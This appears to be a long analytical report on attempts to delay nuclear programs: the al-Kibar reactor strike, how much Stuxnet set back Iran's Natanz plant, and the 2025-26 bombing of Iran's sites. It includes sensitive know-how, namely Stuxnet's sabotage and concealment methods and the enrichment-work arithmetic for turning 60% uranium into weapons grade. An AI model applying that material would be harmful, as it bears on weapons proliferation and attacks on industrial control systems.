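The reactor was at al-Kibar, in a canyon near the Euphrates in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. It would have used carbon dioxide as a coolant and graphite to slow its neutrons. Graphite absorbs so few neutrons that such a reactor can run on natural uranium, so Syria could have made plutonium without enriching uranium.

In April 2008, American intelligence officials told reporters that Syria had probably begun building the al-Kibar reactor in 2001 with North Korean help (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). They said it closely resembled the reactor at Yongbyon, which makes North Korea's plutonium. Only North Korea had built this type in the past 35 years. Al-Kibar had no power lines, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the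 Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) estimated the reactor's thermal power at 25 megawatts or more. At 25 megawatts, a reactor can make roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year, which is less than the agency's significant quantity of 8 kg but enough for a bomb by lower estimates of how much plutonium one needs.

The United States was slow to work out what Syria was building. From 2001 it gathered signs of dealings between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians, and it later traced these dealings back to about 1997. By 2005 it had narrowed the search to Deir ez-Zor, where satellite images showed a large building of unknown purpose. Syria had already added thin outer walls and a false roof, which hid the building's resemblance to North Korea's Yongbyon reactor.

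Israel knew even less in 2006. Amos Yadlin, who then ran its military intelligence, has put its knowledge at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). In David Makovsky's account, which the magazine retells, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission, in early March 2007 while he was at an IAEA meeting. In less than an hour they copied the contents of his computer, including photographs taken inside the al-Kibar building. That spring American analysts also obtained dozens of hand-held photographs. They matched the windows, doors and ducts to satellite images, and the pattern of control-rod and refueling tubes to that of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor.

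### Diplomacy or force

Prime Minister Ehud Olmert saw the Mossad material on 8 March and later asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush refused. His administration preferred to expose the project and put diplomatic pressure on Assad, but Olmert thought that would not be enough.

They disagreed partly about how much time was left. Yadlin's analysts thought Israel had about two months before the reactor began operating. American officials said that Syria finished the pump house and pipeline in early August and that the reactor could have started at any time after that, although weeks or months of testing were likely. Once the reactor was running, bombing it could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. An attacker who waited to see whether diplomacy worked might therefore have lost the chance to strike without that risk.

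Early on 6 September Israeli aircraft collapsed the reactor hall. Syria had not yet loaded any fuel.

### The silence

Yadlin recalls that Israel's leaders also had to consider how Assad would respond. Israel made no announcement, and according to NTI, Syria "quietly protested the violation of its airspace". The Bush administration briefed 22 members of Congress that autumn but told the public nothing for seven months. One official said in April 2008 that confirming the strike publicly would have put Syria under great pressure to retaliate, and that this risk had since receded. Members of Congress complained of a "veil of secrecy", according to The Washington Times (2008). Israel did not admit the raid until March 2018.

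Assad also had reason to keep quiet, because he denied that Syria had any undeclared nuclear site and so could hardly demand revenge for losing one. Syrian crews covered the ruins with tarpaulins and removed equipment, much of it at night. They blew up the ruins on 10 October and had buried what remained by the end of the month. The silence left Assad free not to go to war, though nobody can show that he would have done so if Israel had boasted about the raid.

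By the time the IAEA first visited in June 2008, most of the evidence was gone because Syria had leveled the site about eight months earlier. In its 2011 report, the IAEA regretted that governments had withheld what they knew and that Israel had used force before the agency could establish the facts.

### What inspectors found

Syria told IAEA inspectors that the building had been a missile facility. The agency found this hard to reconcile with the river pumps, which could have cooled a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said the pumps served a civilian water-treatment plant five kilometers away, but it connected them to the plant only after the raid. Samples from the site contained graphite and particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor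 that Syria should have declared. In June its board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council.

Assad's government let inspectors take samples at three related locations in 2024, shortly before it fell. At one of them, inspectors found uranium particles, some of which pointed to the conversion of ore concentrate into uranium oxide (Arms Control Today, 2025). Assad's successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised unrestricted access in June 2025. On 17 July 2026, the new government reported a site that Syria had never declared (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach the nuclear material there (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*).

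They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in finished fuel rods. That is close to a full first load for a reactor of Yongbyon's size. Governments that had watched the store for years seem to have misjudged it. An American official had told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that "Site 99", apparently the same store, held yellowcake (powdered uranium ore concentrate) and other "leftovers".

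The IAEA's report of 1 September confirmed that Syria had been building a nuclear reactor. It also identified a plant in Syria that had made the fuel, and linked one of the three related locations to "planned reprocessing activities" (Associated Press, *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026). Eight days later, the IAEA's board agreed by consensus that Syria was no longer in breach (Murphy, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*, 2026).

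Some questions remain open. In its statement to the board, Britain asked for more information on where the uranium came from (Farrey 2026, *Syria*). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American group that studies proliferation, said the findings left gaps in the information about reprocessing and North Korea's role. Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further (Zappei and Colborne 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

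### Five explanations

The civil war cannot explain why Syria did not start rebuilding soon after the strike, because the war began in 2011, more than three years later. Syria had needed about six years to build the first reactor, so a replacement begun in 2008 would have been a large and visible construction site by the time the war began. The war does help explain why Syria did not rebuild later, especially after Islamic State seized much of Deir ez-Zor in 2014.

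Syria's dependence on North Korea is a better-supported explanation. According to Al Majalla, a former director at Syria's military research center told the broadcaster Al Sharq that North Korea supplied the design and crucial know-how, while Syria provided and guarded the land and built the supporting works. But a dependent state can still rebuild if its supplier is willing. American officials believed that North Koreans kept helping after the raid, probably by assessing the damage, and a senior delegation visited Syria shortly afterward. It is unknown whether Syria asked for a second reactor or whether North Korea refused.

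Syria's shortage of trained people is hard to separate from that dependence, because the North Koreans supplied much of the missing skill. Syria told the IAEA that it had too few qualified people to have built a reactor, but this is weak evidence because it was denying the reactor at the time. According to NTI's *Syria Nuclear Overview*, the country has only one small working research reactor. Secrecy probably made the shortage worse. Another former director at the research center said that staff worked on separate assignments and learned nothing outside their own specialty, so few Syrians can have understood the whole project. One who did was Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, the Assad aide who reportedly ran it. An Israeli sniper shot him in August 2008, according to Al Majalla, and it is not known who took over his nuclear work.

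The fuel plant shows that Syria could do more on its own than outsiders had thought. The IAEA has not established when the plant made the rods. If any of them date from after September 2007, part of the program continued after the raid.

Syria's only known plutonium-production reactor was in one building that bombs could reach. Syria disguised the building but did not harden it, even though Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Yadlin says Israel targeted the reactor because any uranium Syria held would lose its value without one. The 2026 find supports his claim so far, since natural uranium can't be used in a bomb and the fuel rods ended up behind a wall. Axios describes the sites that survived the raid as mostly inactive.

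A detail in the IAEA's 2011 report also suggests that work stopped early. Syria's atomic energy commission had been buying barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation, and after the raid it asked the supplier to stop deliveries. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, and the IAEA said only that it could not exclude a nuclear use. If the barite was for the reactor project, someone in the Syrian government decided not to continue the project soon after the raid, well before the civil war.

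Assad may have chosen not to rebuild because he feared a second strike, but there is no direct evidence of what he feared. Historians know how Saddam Hussein reasoned after Osirak because American forces captured his records. No comparable Syrian records have surfaced, and even the program's technical papers are missing. Assad's behavior is equally consistent with fear of another attack and with a wish to avoid exposure while inspectors were asking questions. A new reactor would have needed a heavy building and a large supply of cooling water, and Israeli and American analysts now knew what to look for.

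The evidence rules out the civil war as the original cause and shows that Syria had no use for the surviving fuel after losing the reactor. It does not show whether Syria was held back by a missing supplier, a shortage of staff or fear of Israel, and all three may have contributed. There is also slight doubt about whether Syria did any rebuilding, because 55 tonnes of fuel rods went undiscovered for almost two decades. But a reactor is much harder to hide than a store of metal, and inspectors with full access have reported no replacement for al-Kibar.

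### How close was Syria?

The case for the strike is that Israel bombed one building, apparently lost no aircraft and started no war, and al-Kibar never made any plutonium. An opinion article in The Algemeiner, *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, argues that the strike denied Assad "a ready source of plutonium". Had the reactor started in late 2007, Syria could have had spent fuel containing a bomb's worth of plutonium by 2009 or 2010, before the civil war. In the net-delay model, the pace of work fell to almost nothing, so the delay lasted until the regime fell.

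The fuel rods strengthen this case because, with nearly a full load of fuel and an almost finished reactor, Syria would have had little left to do before it could start making plutonium. Murphy (2026) reported in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* that Grossi called this type of reactor "very efficient" at producing weapons material, but added that the former government's intentions "cannot be judged".

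But Syria would also have needed a reprocessing plant, and nobody has publicly identified one. Israeli officials wondered in 2008 where the plutonium would be separated. An adviser to Israel's National Security Council said then that Iran was to receive a share of the plutonium, a claim the Bush administration did not endorse. The phrase "planned reprocessing activities" is the first official indication that Syria meant to do the reprocessing itself, but the agency has not reported a finished plant or any separated plutonium. American officials who said that al-Kibar was close to operating meant the reactor. A bomb was probably still years away, but it is unclear how many, because nobody outside Syria has been able to date the reprocessing work.

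Those years might have given Bush's approach time to work. Inspectors could have measured a standing reactor, and Assad could not have buried it without destroying it himself. But he stalled the IAEA for years over a site he had already cleared, and he would have had more to protect if the reactor had survived. Al-Kibar was also easier to misuse than Osirak, because no inspectors visited it and its foreign technicians came from North Korea. Exposing the reactor would have had to get inspectors in before Syria loaded the fuel. Otherwise, Israel would again have had to decide whether to strike, this time with a radioactive target.

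## How much time did Stuxnet cost Iran?

Israel stopped Syria's reactor project by destroying one building, but Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz had no single part whose loss would stop it. The plant held thousands of identical centrifuges that often broke, and its engineers were used to replacing them. Stuxnet, malicious software that took over the plant's control equipment, was built to break more centrifuges. Most analysts believe the United States and Israel created it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* classifies both Stuxnet and the Osirak raid as preventive force.

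Published estimates range from a three-year delay to a speedup of Iran's program. All of them rest on thin evidence, because Iran has said little about its losses. The best figures come from IAEA inspectors, who could count centrifuges and measure uranium but never got a close look at the control equipment.

### How it broke centrifuges

Natanz used the IR-1, a European centrifuge design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never managed to run it reliably. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the control-systems consultant Ralph Langner estimates that it performed at best half as well as it should have. Iran coped by building new centrifuges faster than the old ones broke, and by designing the plant to tolerate failures. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbors and staff replaced it while the rest kept running. A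 saboteur who broke a few more rotors than usual could therefore expect the engineers to blame the centrifuges' unreliability.

Symantec, an American computer security company, and Langner both found two methods of attack in Stuxnet's code. The older one was active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It closed valves in six of a module's eighteen cascades, so that gas built up and strained the rotors. To hide this, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings beforehand and played them to the control room in a loop during the attack. Langner thinks the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, though not necessarily while the attack was running. He does not know how much damage this version did, if any.

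The second method changed the speed of the rotors. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* dates the known versions of the malware to June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. These versions ran the centrifuges about a third too fast for fifteen minutes. About a month later, they slowed the rotors almost to a stop and sped them up again, taking them through speeds at which they vibrate and can crack.

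Langner says that only the older of Stuxnet's two attack methods replayed recorded readings, and that many accounts mix up the two when they describe operators watching recordings while their centrifuges tore themselves apart. The later method suspended the plant's own control program during the attack. Any screen that took its figures from that program would have kept displaying the last normal speed, and nobody would have found this odd, since the speed is supposed to stay constant. The later code also switched off the warnings that should have alerted operators to a change of speed.

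The evidence that this code was aimed at Natanz is strong but indirect. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) point out that the normal motor speed written into the code almost exactly matched the IR-1's. But they could not confirm that Natanz used the two brands of power equipment the code searched for, and the IAEA did not know either. Langner adds that nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers the malware infected. The link between Stuxnet and the broken centrifuges is therefore an inference from timing and design, though a reasonable one.

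### A thousand centrifuges

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed there in November 2009. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and his colleagues that up to 10% of IR-1 centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year. At that rate, even with every centrifuge running, the plant would have taken more than a year to lose as many as it lost in a few months.

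Albright and colleagues compiled the figures below from the IAEA's quarterly reports. The third column is based on 164 centrifuges per cascade. The last column covers module A26, the worst hit of the plant's three modules.

| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Centrifuges enriching uranium | A26 cascades out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 28 | 4,592 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 24 | 3,936 | 0 |
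| 31 January 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 24 | 3,936 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 23 | 3,772 | 6 |

The number of centrifuges enriching uranium hardly changed during the worst of the breakage. In November 2009, six of A26's eighteen cascades were enriching uranium and the other twelve were under vacuum, which usually means they were spinning empty. By the end of January, six were enriching, eleven were disconnected and one was under vacuum. On these figures, most of the centrifuges that Iran lost had not been enriching uranium. Albright and colleagues suspect that some of the working cascades also broke down, and that the operators rushed spares into those first.

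Natanz made significantly more low-enriched uranium per month between November 2009 and February 2010 than in the months before, and it held that rate for most of the year. By October 2011 it was making about 150 kg a month, according to *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011). The stockpile grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*.

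These totals don't rule out a delay, since production might have risen faster without the attack. The plant was running badly. In 2010 Iran had to feed in more uranium gas to get the same output, and by 2011 it needed more centrifuges for each kilogram of enriched uranium. In mid-November 2010 it stopped all enrichment for a time and gave no reason. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked at once in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible. Iran may have shut the plant down to repair damage or remove the malware.

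But the IR-1 had always run badly. In 2008 a foreign official told Albright's institute that Iran was already running the machines below their intended speed so that fewer would break. The number of centrifuges running in A26 began to fall between June and August 2009. Albright and colleagues think the malware could have needed months to travel from an infected personal computer to the plant's isolated control systems, so it may have arrived too late to explain the start of that fall. They also considered a bad batch of parts, but thought this less likely because it would not explain why the centrifuges ran for so long before failing.

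### Estimates of the delay

Officials gave the longest estimates. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, put the delay at two to three years, according to *Strategic Cyber Effects*, a textbook chapter. *Stuxnet*, an article in the Inquiries Journal, cites American officials who claimed eighteen months to two years. It's hard to know what these figures measure, because none of the officials is reported to have explained how they were calculated. The officials also had a stake in the answer. Langner remarks that David Sanger of the New York Times found perhaps five to ten senior officials eager to boast about a top-secret operation.

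Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran back two years, but his account of the plant makes that hard to believe. He writes that in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. He concludes that even if an attack had destroyed every working centrifuge at once, the setback would have been no longer than two years. If so, losing a quarter as many over several months should have delayed Iran much less. Langner explains the longer delay by arguing that the attack also exhausted and confused Iran's engineers. That may be true, but no public evidence shows how many months it added.

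The IAEA's figures allow a rough check of the American officials' claim. Iran had 4,592 centrifuges enriching uranium in August 2009. It did not get back to that number until November 2010, when the agency reported about 1,000 more than in August 2010. By this measure Iran lost about fifteen months of growth at Natanz, a little less than the officials claimed. It lost more if it would otherwise have kept expanding, and less if something other than Stuxnet caused part of the decline. But Iran had no identifiable loss of enriched uranium over those fifteen months, because the remaining centrifuges produced more than the larger number had.

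Two estimates from soon after the attack fit these figures better. In February 2011 Albright's institute wrote in a draft report, which the Washington Post obtained and Daily Alert excerpted, that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium. The political scientist Jon Lindsay similarly writes, in a line the Cato Institute quotes, that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

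In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, found the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argued that in hindsight the attack may have helped Iran. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* and Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarize her reasons. The malware exposed weaknesses that Iran would not otherwise have noticed, and Iran tightened security in response. After the malware was discovered, Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels, while the rest of the world believed that the attack had set the program back.

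Barzashka is right that the evidence of damage is weak, but her case that the attack helped Iran is weaker. Iran was already adding centrifuges steadily before the breakages and filled a third module while module A26 was in trouble, so later growth is poor evidence that the attack spurred it on. Her claim that the attack gave other governments false reassurance also goes too far, because IAEA inspectors kept visiting Natanz and their quarterly reports showed that the program wasn't crippled. Her argument about tighter security is the most plausible, though nobody can say how much it sped up or improved Iran's enrichment.

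The public record therefore suggests that Stuxnet delayed the growth of one plant by about a year and delayed the growth of the stockpile little or not at all. This doesn't show that it delayed a bomb, because Iran had not, as far as anyone knows, decided to build one, and Langner thinks it was in no hurry to stockpile enriched uranium. In the terms of the net-delay model, the program had a lot of slack, since Iran kept thousands of spare centrifuges in storage and could lose a thousand without missing any deadline it had set itself.

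### Why so large an operation did so little

Writing in the journal Security Studies, Lindsay argued that weapons like Stuxnet mostly give strong states a small extra advantage over weak ones, because building them is so complicated and their effects are so uncertain. Much of the early commentary had instead treated Stuxnet as the start of a new kind of war, in which weak states could cripple strong ones with cyberattacks.

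Langner's analysis of the code supports the first half of this. The attackers needed detailed knowledge of the plant's layout, down to the settings on individual instruments. He is also convinced that they tested the malware on a working IR-1 cascade filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently. Few governments could build such a cascade in secret.

The attackers used Stuxnet sparingly. Langner thinks the older version could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at a time by letting the pressure rise until the gas turned solid, but it monitored the machines and stopped before that happened. A mass failure would have sent Iranian engineers looking for a cause, and they would have found it fairly easily. The attackers chose to do a little damage over a long time rather than a lot at once. Secrecy kept the operation going but limited what it could achieve, and Iran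 was replacing broken centrifuges anyway.

The need for secrecy also made the attack difficult to time. Barzashka objects to the timing because Iran was not close to a weapon in 2009. Firstpost's *Stuxnet virus strengthened Iranian nuclear programme* quotes her argument that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had already begun making weapons-grade uranium. That seems right, since every working centrifuge would count in a rush for a bomb, and a sudden loss could give other governments weeks they needed. But the attackers could not easily have saved Stuxnet for that day. Iran kept changing the plant, including the number of centrifuges in a cascade, and Langner notes that such changes would have made the older version useless. Iran might also have discovered Stuxnet while the attackers waited.

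Stuxnet was also only part of a wider effort by Iran's opponents. They had already sold Iran doctored equipment, including centrifuge power units it bought in Turkey, and had spent years obstructing its purchases abroad. Albright and colleagues credit this wider effort with slowing the centrifuge program significantly. Lindsay has since moved toward a similar view. The summary of a talk he gave at the Hertie School in Berlin describes Stuxnet as one part of a set of covert campaigns over two decades. Together, these efforts may have delayed Iran by years, but nobody has been able to separate Stuxnet's share of the delay from the rest.

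### What secrecy gained

The strongest argument for Stuxnet is political. It let foreign governments break equipment at Natanz, a closely guarded nuclear plant, without bombing it, and no war followed. Lindsay writes that cyber operations are most attractive when deterrence is intact, meaning that an open attack looks too dangerous.

Deniability also gave Iran a way to avoid retaliating. On 23 November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of its atomic energy organization, said that vigilant staff had caught the virus before it did any harm. A few days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges". The Congressional Research Service's *The Stuxnet Computer Worm* (2010) likewise reported that Iranian officials spoke only of minor damage. A government that says it has suffered almost nothing has no reason to retaliate, and Bashar al-Assad had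 used much the same logic after al-Kibar. Iran's leaders could hardly have played down visible bomb damage in this way.

Secrecy also led the engineers to suspect themselves and each other. Sanger's reporting describes recriminations, temporary shutdowns of large blocks of centrifuges and the firing of nuclear scientists. Langner argues that the attackers' aim was to make Iran's engineers doubt that they could run a stolen design at all. Pakistan had gone from nothing to enriched uranium in about two years, he writes, while Iran took more than ten with more money and better electronics. Most of that delay came before Stuxnet, so it is evidence of Iran's difficulties more than of the malware's success, but it does suggest why the engineers would have been ready to blame themselves.

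### How the attack was found, and what was lost

In 2007, someone uploaded part of the older version to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The 2009 version attracted far more attention because it could spread by itself from one Windows computer to another. It used several Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about, along with stolen digital certificates that made it look like legitimate software. Langner thinks the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant and needed the malware to get in through contractors' laptops and memory sticks. But these features also showed that its creators were unusually well equipped. VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, found it in the summer of 2010.

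MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports Symantec's finding that by the end of September 2010 Stuxnet had spread far beyond Natanz and infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran. Symantec traced 12,000 of the infections back to five organizations that the attackers had targeted first. According to Langner, Stuxnet escaped because contractors at Natanz carried it to their other clients, not because of a programming error. The attackers had built it to report back on the computers it reached, so they must have expected it to spread.

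The attackers lost their advantages after Stuxnet was discovered. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the connection to the servers they used to direct the operation, so they could no longer change the malware or watch what it was doing. Langner says they had never had a way to switch it off once it was in the plant's controllers. By early January 2011 software companies had patched every known flaw that Stuxnet used, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Stuxnet Information and Resources* (2011). The discovery also gave Iran's engineers an explanation for failures that they had been blaming on bad parts or each other.

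The patches closed the way into Windows, but the malware did its damage in industrial controllers, mostly by exploiting how they were designed to work. Langner expects such weaknesses to last for years. The method therefore remained available to its inventors and to anyone who studied the published code. He argues that imitators would not need a government's resources if they chose easier targets than an enrichment plant, such as power stations that all use similar equipment. Albright and colleagues also warned of imitators in December 2010, and added that hostile countries might now feel justified in attacking American facilities.

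Iran built up its cyber forces after Stuxnet. In January 2013 General William Shelton of the US Air Force warned publicly about their growth and linked it to the attack on Natanz. Stuxnet probably sped up this growth, since a state has an obvious reason to want a weapon that was used against it, but it is unlikely to be the only cause. Langner counted about thirty countries with offensive cyber programs in 2013, and most of them had never suffered an attack like Stuxnet.

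Natanz remained a target after Stuxnet. A fire in July 2020 destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant there, and an explosion in April 2021 cut the power and damaged centrifuges, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Both were cruder sabotage than Stuxnet, and Iran knew about the damage the same day.

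## What have the attacks since June 2025 done to Iran's nuclear program?

Iran's opponents had sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz for years, mostly without saying so. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing the plant openly, and the United States joined on 22 June. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and that war had not ended by late November. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant that inspectors had seen running. It also stopped most inspections, so nobody outside Iran can now say for certain where its enriched uranium is.

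### The program on 13 June 2025

A 2015 agreement with six world powers limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%. Donald Trump took the United States out of it in May 2018, and a year later Iran began dropping its commitments one by one. By June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran had 125 full-sized cascades with more than 20,000 centrifuges in three plants. The main plant at Natanz enriched uranium to 5%. A pilot plant on the same site and a plant at Fordow, dug into a mountain near Qom, enriched it to as much as 60%.

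The agency estimated Iran's stockpile that day at 9,875 kg of enriched uranium. Most of it was enriched to 5% or less, but 440.9 kg was enriched to 60%, 32 kg more than about four weeks earlier. No other NPT member without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to that level.

Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reports that the 60% stock was enough for ten nuclear weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, if Iran enriched it further. The stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the significant quantity of 25 kg. In practice Iran would get slightly fewer bombs, because enrichment leaves some uranium-235 in the waste.

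Enriching Iran's 60% uranium to weapons grade would take little work. Making weapons-grade uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 takes about 5,400 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment, if the starting material is natural uranium and the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. Starting from 60%, with waste that contains 20%, it takes about 60 units, roughly 1% as much, and uses 49 kg of the stock. If each centrifuge does five units a year, a typical outside estimate for the IR-6, one of Iran's newer models, a single cascade of 174 would finish in about four weeks. To take away Iran's quick route to a bomb, an attacker therefore had to destroy or capture the uranium, or else destroy nearly every centrifuge Iran had, including those in storage.

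Before the attacks, no outsider knew how many centrifuges Iran had in storage. Iran had shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in February 2021 and removed the IAEA's cameras in June 2022. The agency has said it will never be able to reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran made in those years.

There was little evidence of a weapons project. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that American agencies did not think Iran was building a nuclear weapon. At the end of May the IAEA described how Iran had hidden nuclear material and activities at four undeclared locations in the past. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* (2025), the IAEA found clear safeguards violations but no evidence of a current illicit program.

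The agency's board nonetheless found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. After an earlier censure in November 2024, Iran had announced that it would quadruple its monthly output of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. This time it wrote to the agency the same day to declare a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June but cancelled when the bombing began.

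### Twelve days in June

Israel's campaign lasted from 13 to 24 June. The IAEA stopped inspections on the first day for safety reasons and tracked the damage through commercial satellite images. By 19 June these showed hits at Natanz, at two sites that made centrifuge parts, and at the unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab, which could have produced plutonium. By 21 June the agency had also reported damage at Isfahan. Israel said it had also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists.

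Fordow's halls lie too deep for any bomb Israel is known to have. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that day.

| Site | What Iran did there | What the IAEA reported after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
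| Natanz, main plant | Enriched uranium to 5% | Extensive damage, with signs of direct hits on the underground halls |
| Natanz, pilot plant | Enriched uranium to 60% | Surface part destroyed, underground part extensively damaged |
| Fordow | Enriched uranium to 60% | "Very significant damage" expected |
| Isfahan | Converted uranium, made fuel and centrifuge parts | Damage to the conversion plant, including its uranium metal section, and to the fuel plants and centrifuge workshop |
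| Karaj and Tehran | Made centrifuge parts | Two buildings destroyed at Karaj, one hit in Tehran |
| Khondab | Made heavy water, was building a reactor | Reactor hit, heavy-water plant no longer working |

The entry for Fordow is an inference by IAEA director general Rafael Grossi, based on the size of the bombs and how poorly centrifuges tolerate vibration. No inspector has entered the halls since the attack to check. The attackers did not strike thirteen other declared facilities, including the Bushehr power reactor and the Tehran research reactor.

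Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the campaign and, after the American strikes, at a US base in Qatar. It also accused the IAEA's director general of partiality (Alvira, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, 2026). A ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

### Months or years

Trump announced within hours that the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main enrichment sites. Estimates of the delay to the program soon ranged from a few months to many years.

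| Who | When | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked preliminary assessment | 24 June 2025 | A delay of a few months |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | 25 June | Several key facilities destroyed, which Iran would need years to rebuild |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | 25 June | Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons set back by "many years" |
| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Late June | A few cascades could be enriching again within months |
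| Sean Parnell, Pentagon spokesman | 2 July | One to two years, probably closer to two |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they are about different things. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding whole plants, and Grossi about getting a few cascades to run somewhere. Iran might get a few cascades running in months and still need years to rebuild the plants. The Israeli commission was talking about weapons, which also require uranium metal, a working design and people who know how to build it.

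The estimates also depend on what survived. According to press accounts of the leaked assessment, its analysts thought that Iran had moved much of its enriched uranium before the American strikes and that many centrifuges were still intact. The estimated delay is far longer if the uranium is buried beyond reach and Iran has few spare centrifuges. Nobody could settle either point without getting inside the sites.

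Officials of the governments that carried out the strikes gave the longer estimates, as American officials did after Stuxnet. The leaked assessment came from an agency within the Pentagon, which had no obvious motive to understate the damage. But its analysts had worked from about two days of evidence, and the administration pointed out that they had low confidence in the assessment.

In September 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security made the most detailed independent estimate. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports that the institute counted nearly 22,000 centrifuges knocked out and saw "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at the bombed plants. These findings fit the satellite evidence but apply only to those plants, so they exclude centrifuges that Iran never installed there.

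Later evidence favors the longer estimates for the bombed sites. In October 2026 Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild them, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported regular movement at some of them that inspectors could not explain. Crews may have been clearing debris or recovering equipment. But sixteen months without rebuilding does not show that Iran was unable to rebuild, because it would have been foolish to put new centrifuges where the United States and Israel had already struck and were threatening to strike again.

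In the net-delay model, all these figures are estimates of D. Iran's pace since the strikes has become much harder to see.

### How the inspectors lost access

On the first day of the attacks, Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, wrote to the IAEA that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer. Iran has never reported where the uranium at the bombed sites went.

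The IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June. On 25 June, one day after the ceasefire, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. The law made further cooperation depend on a decision by the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's highest security body. In a September statement, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that a national law could create obligations inside Iran but could not change Iran's treaty obligations to the agency (IAEA, 2025).

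On 9 September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume at every declared site, including the bombed ones. Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities that autumn, as the IAEA (2025) reported in November, but did not reach any of the bombed ones.

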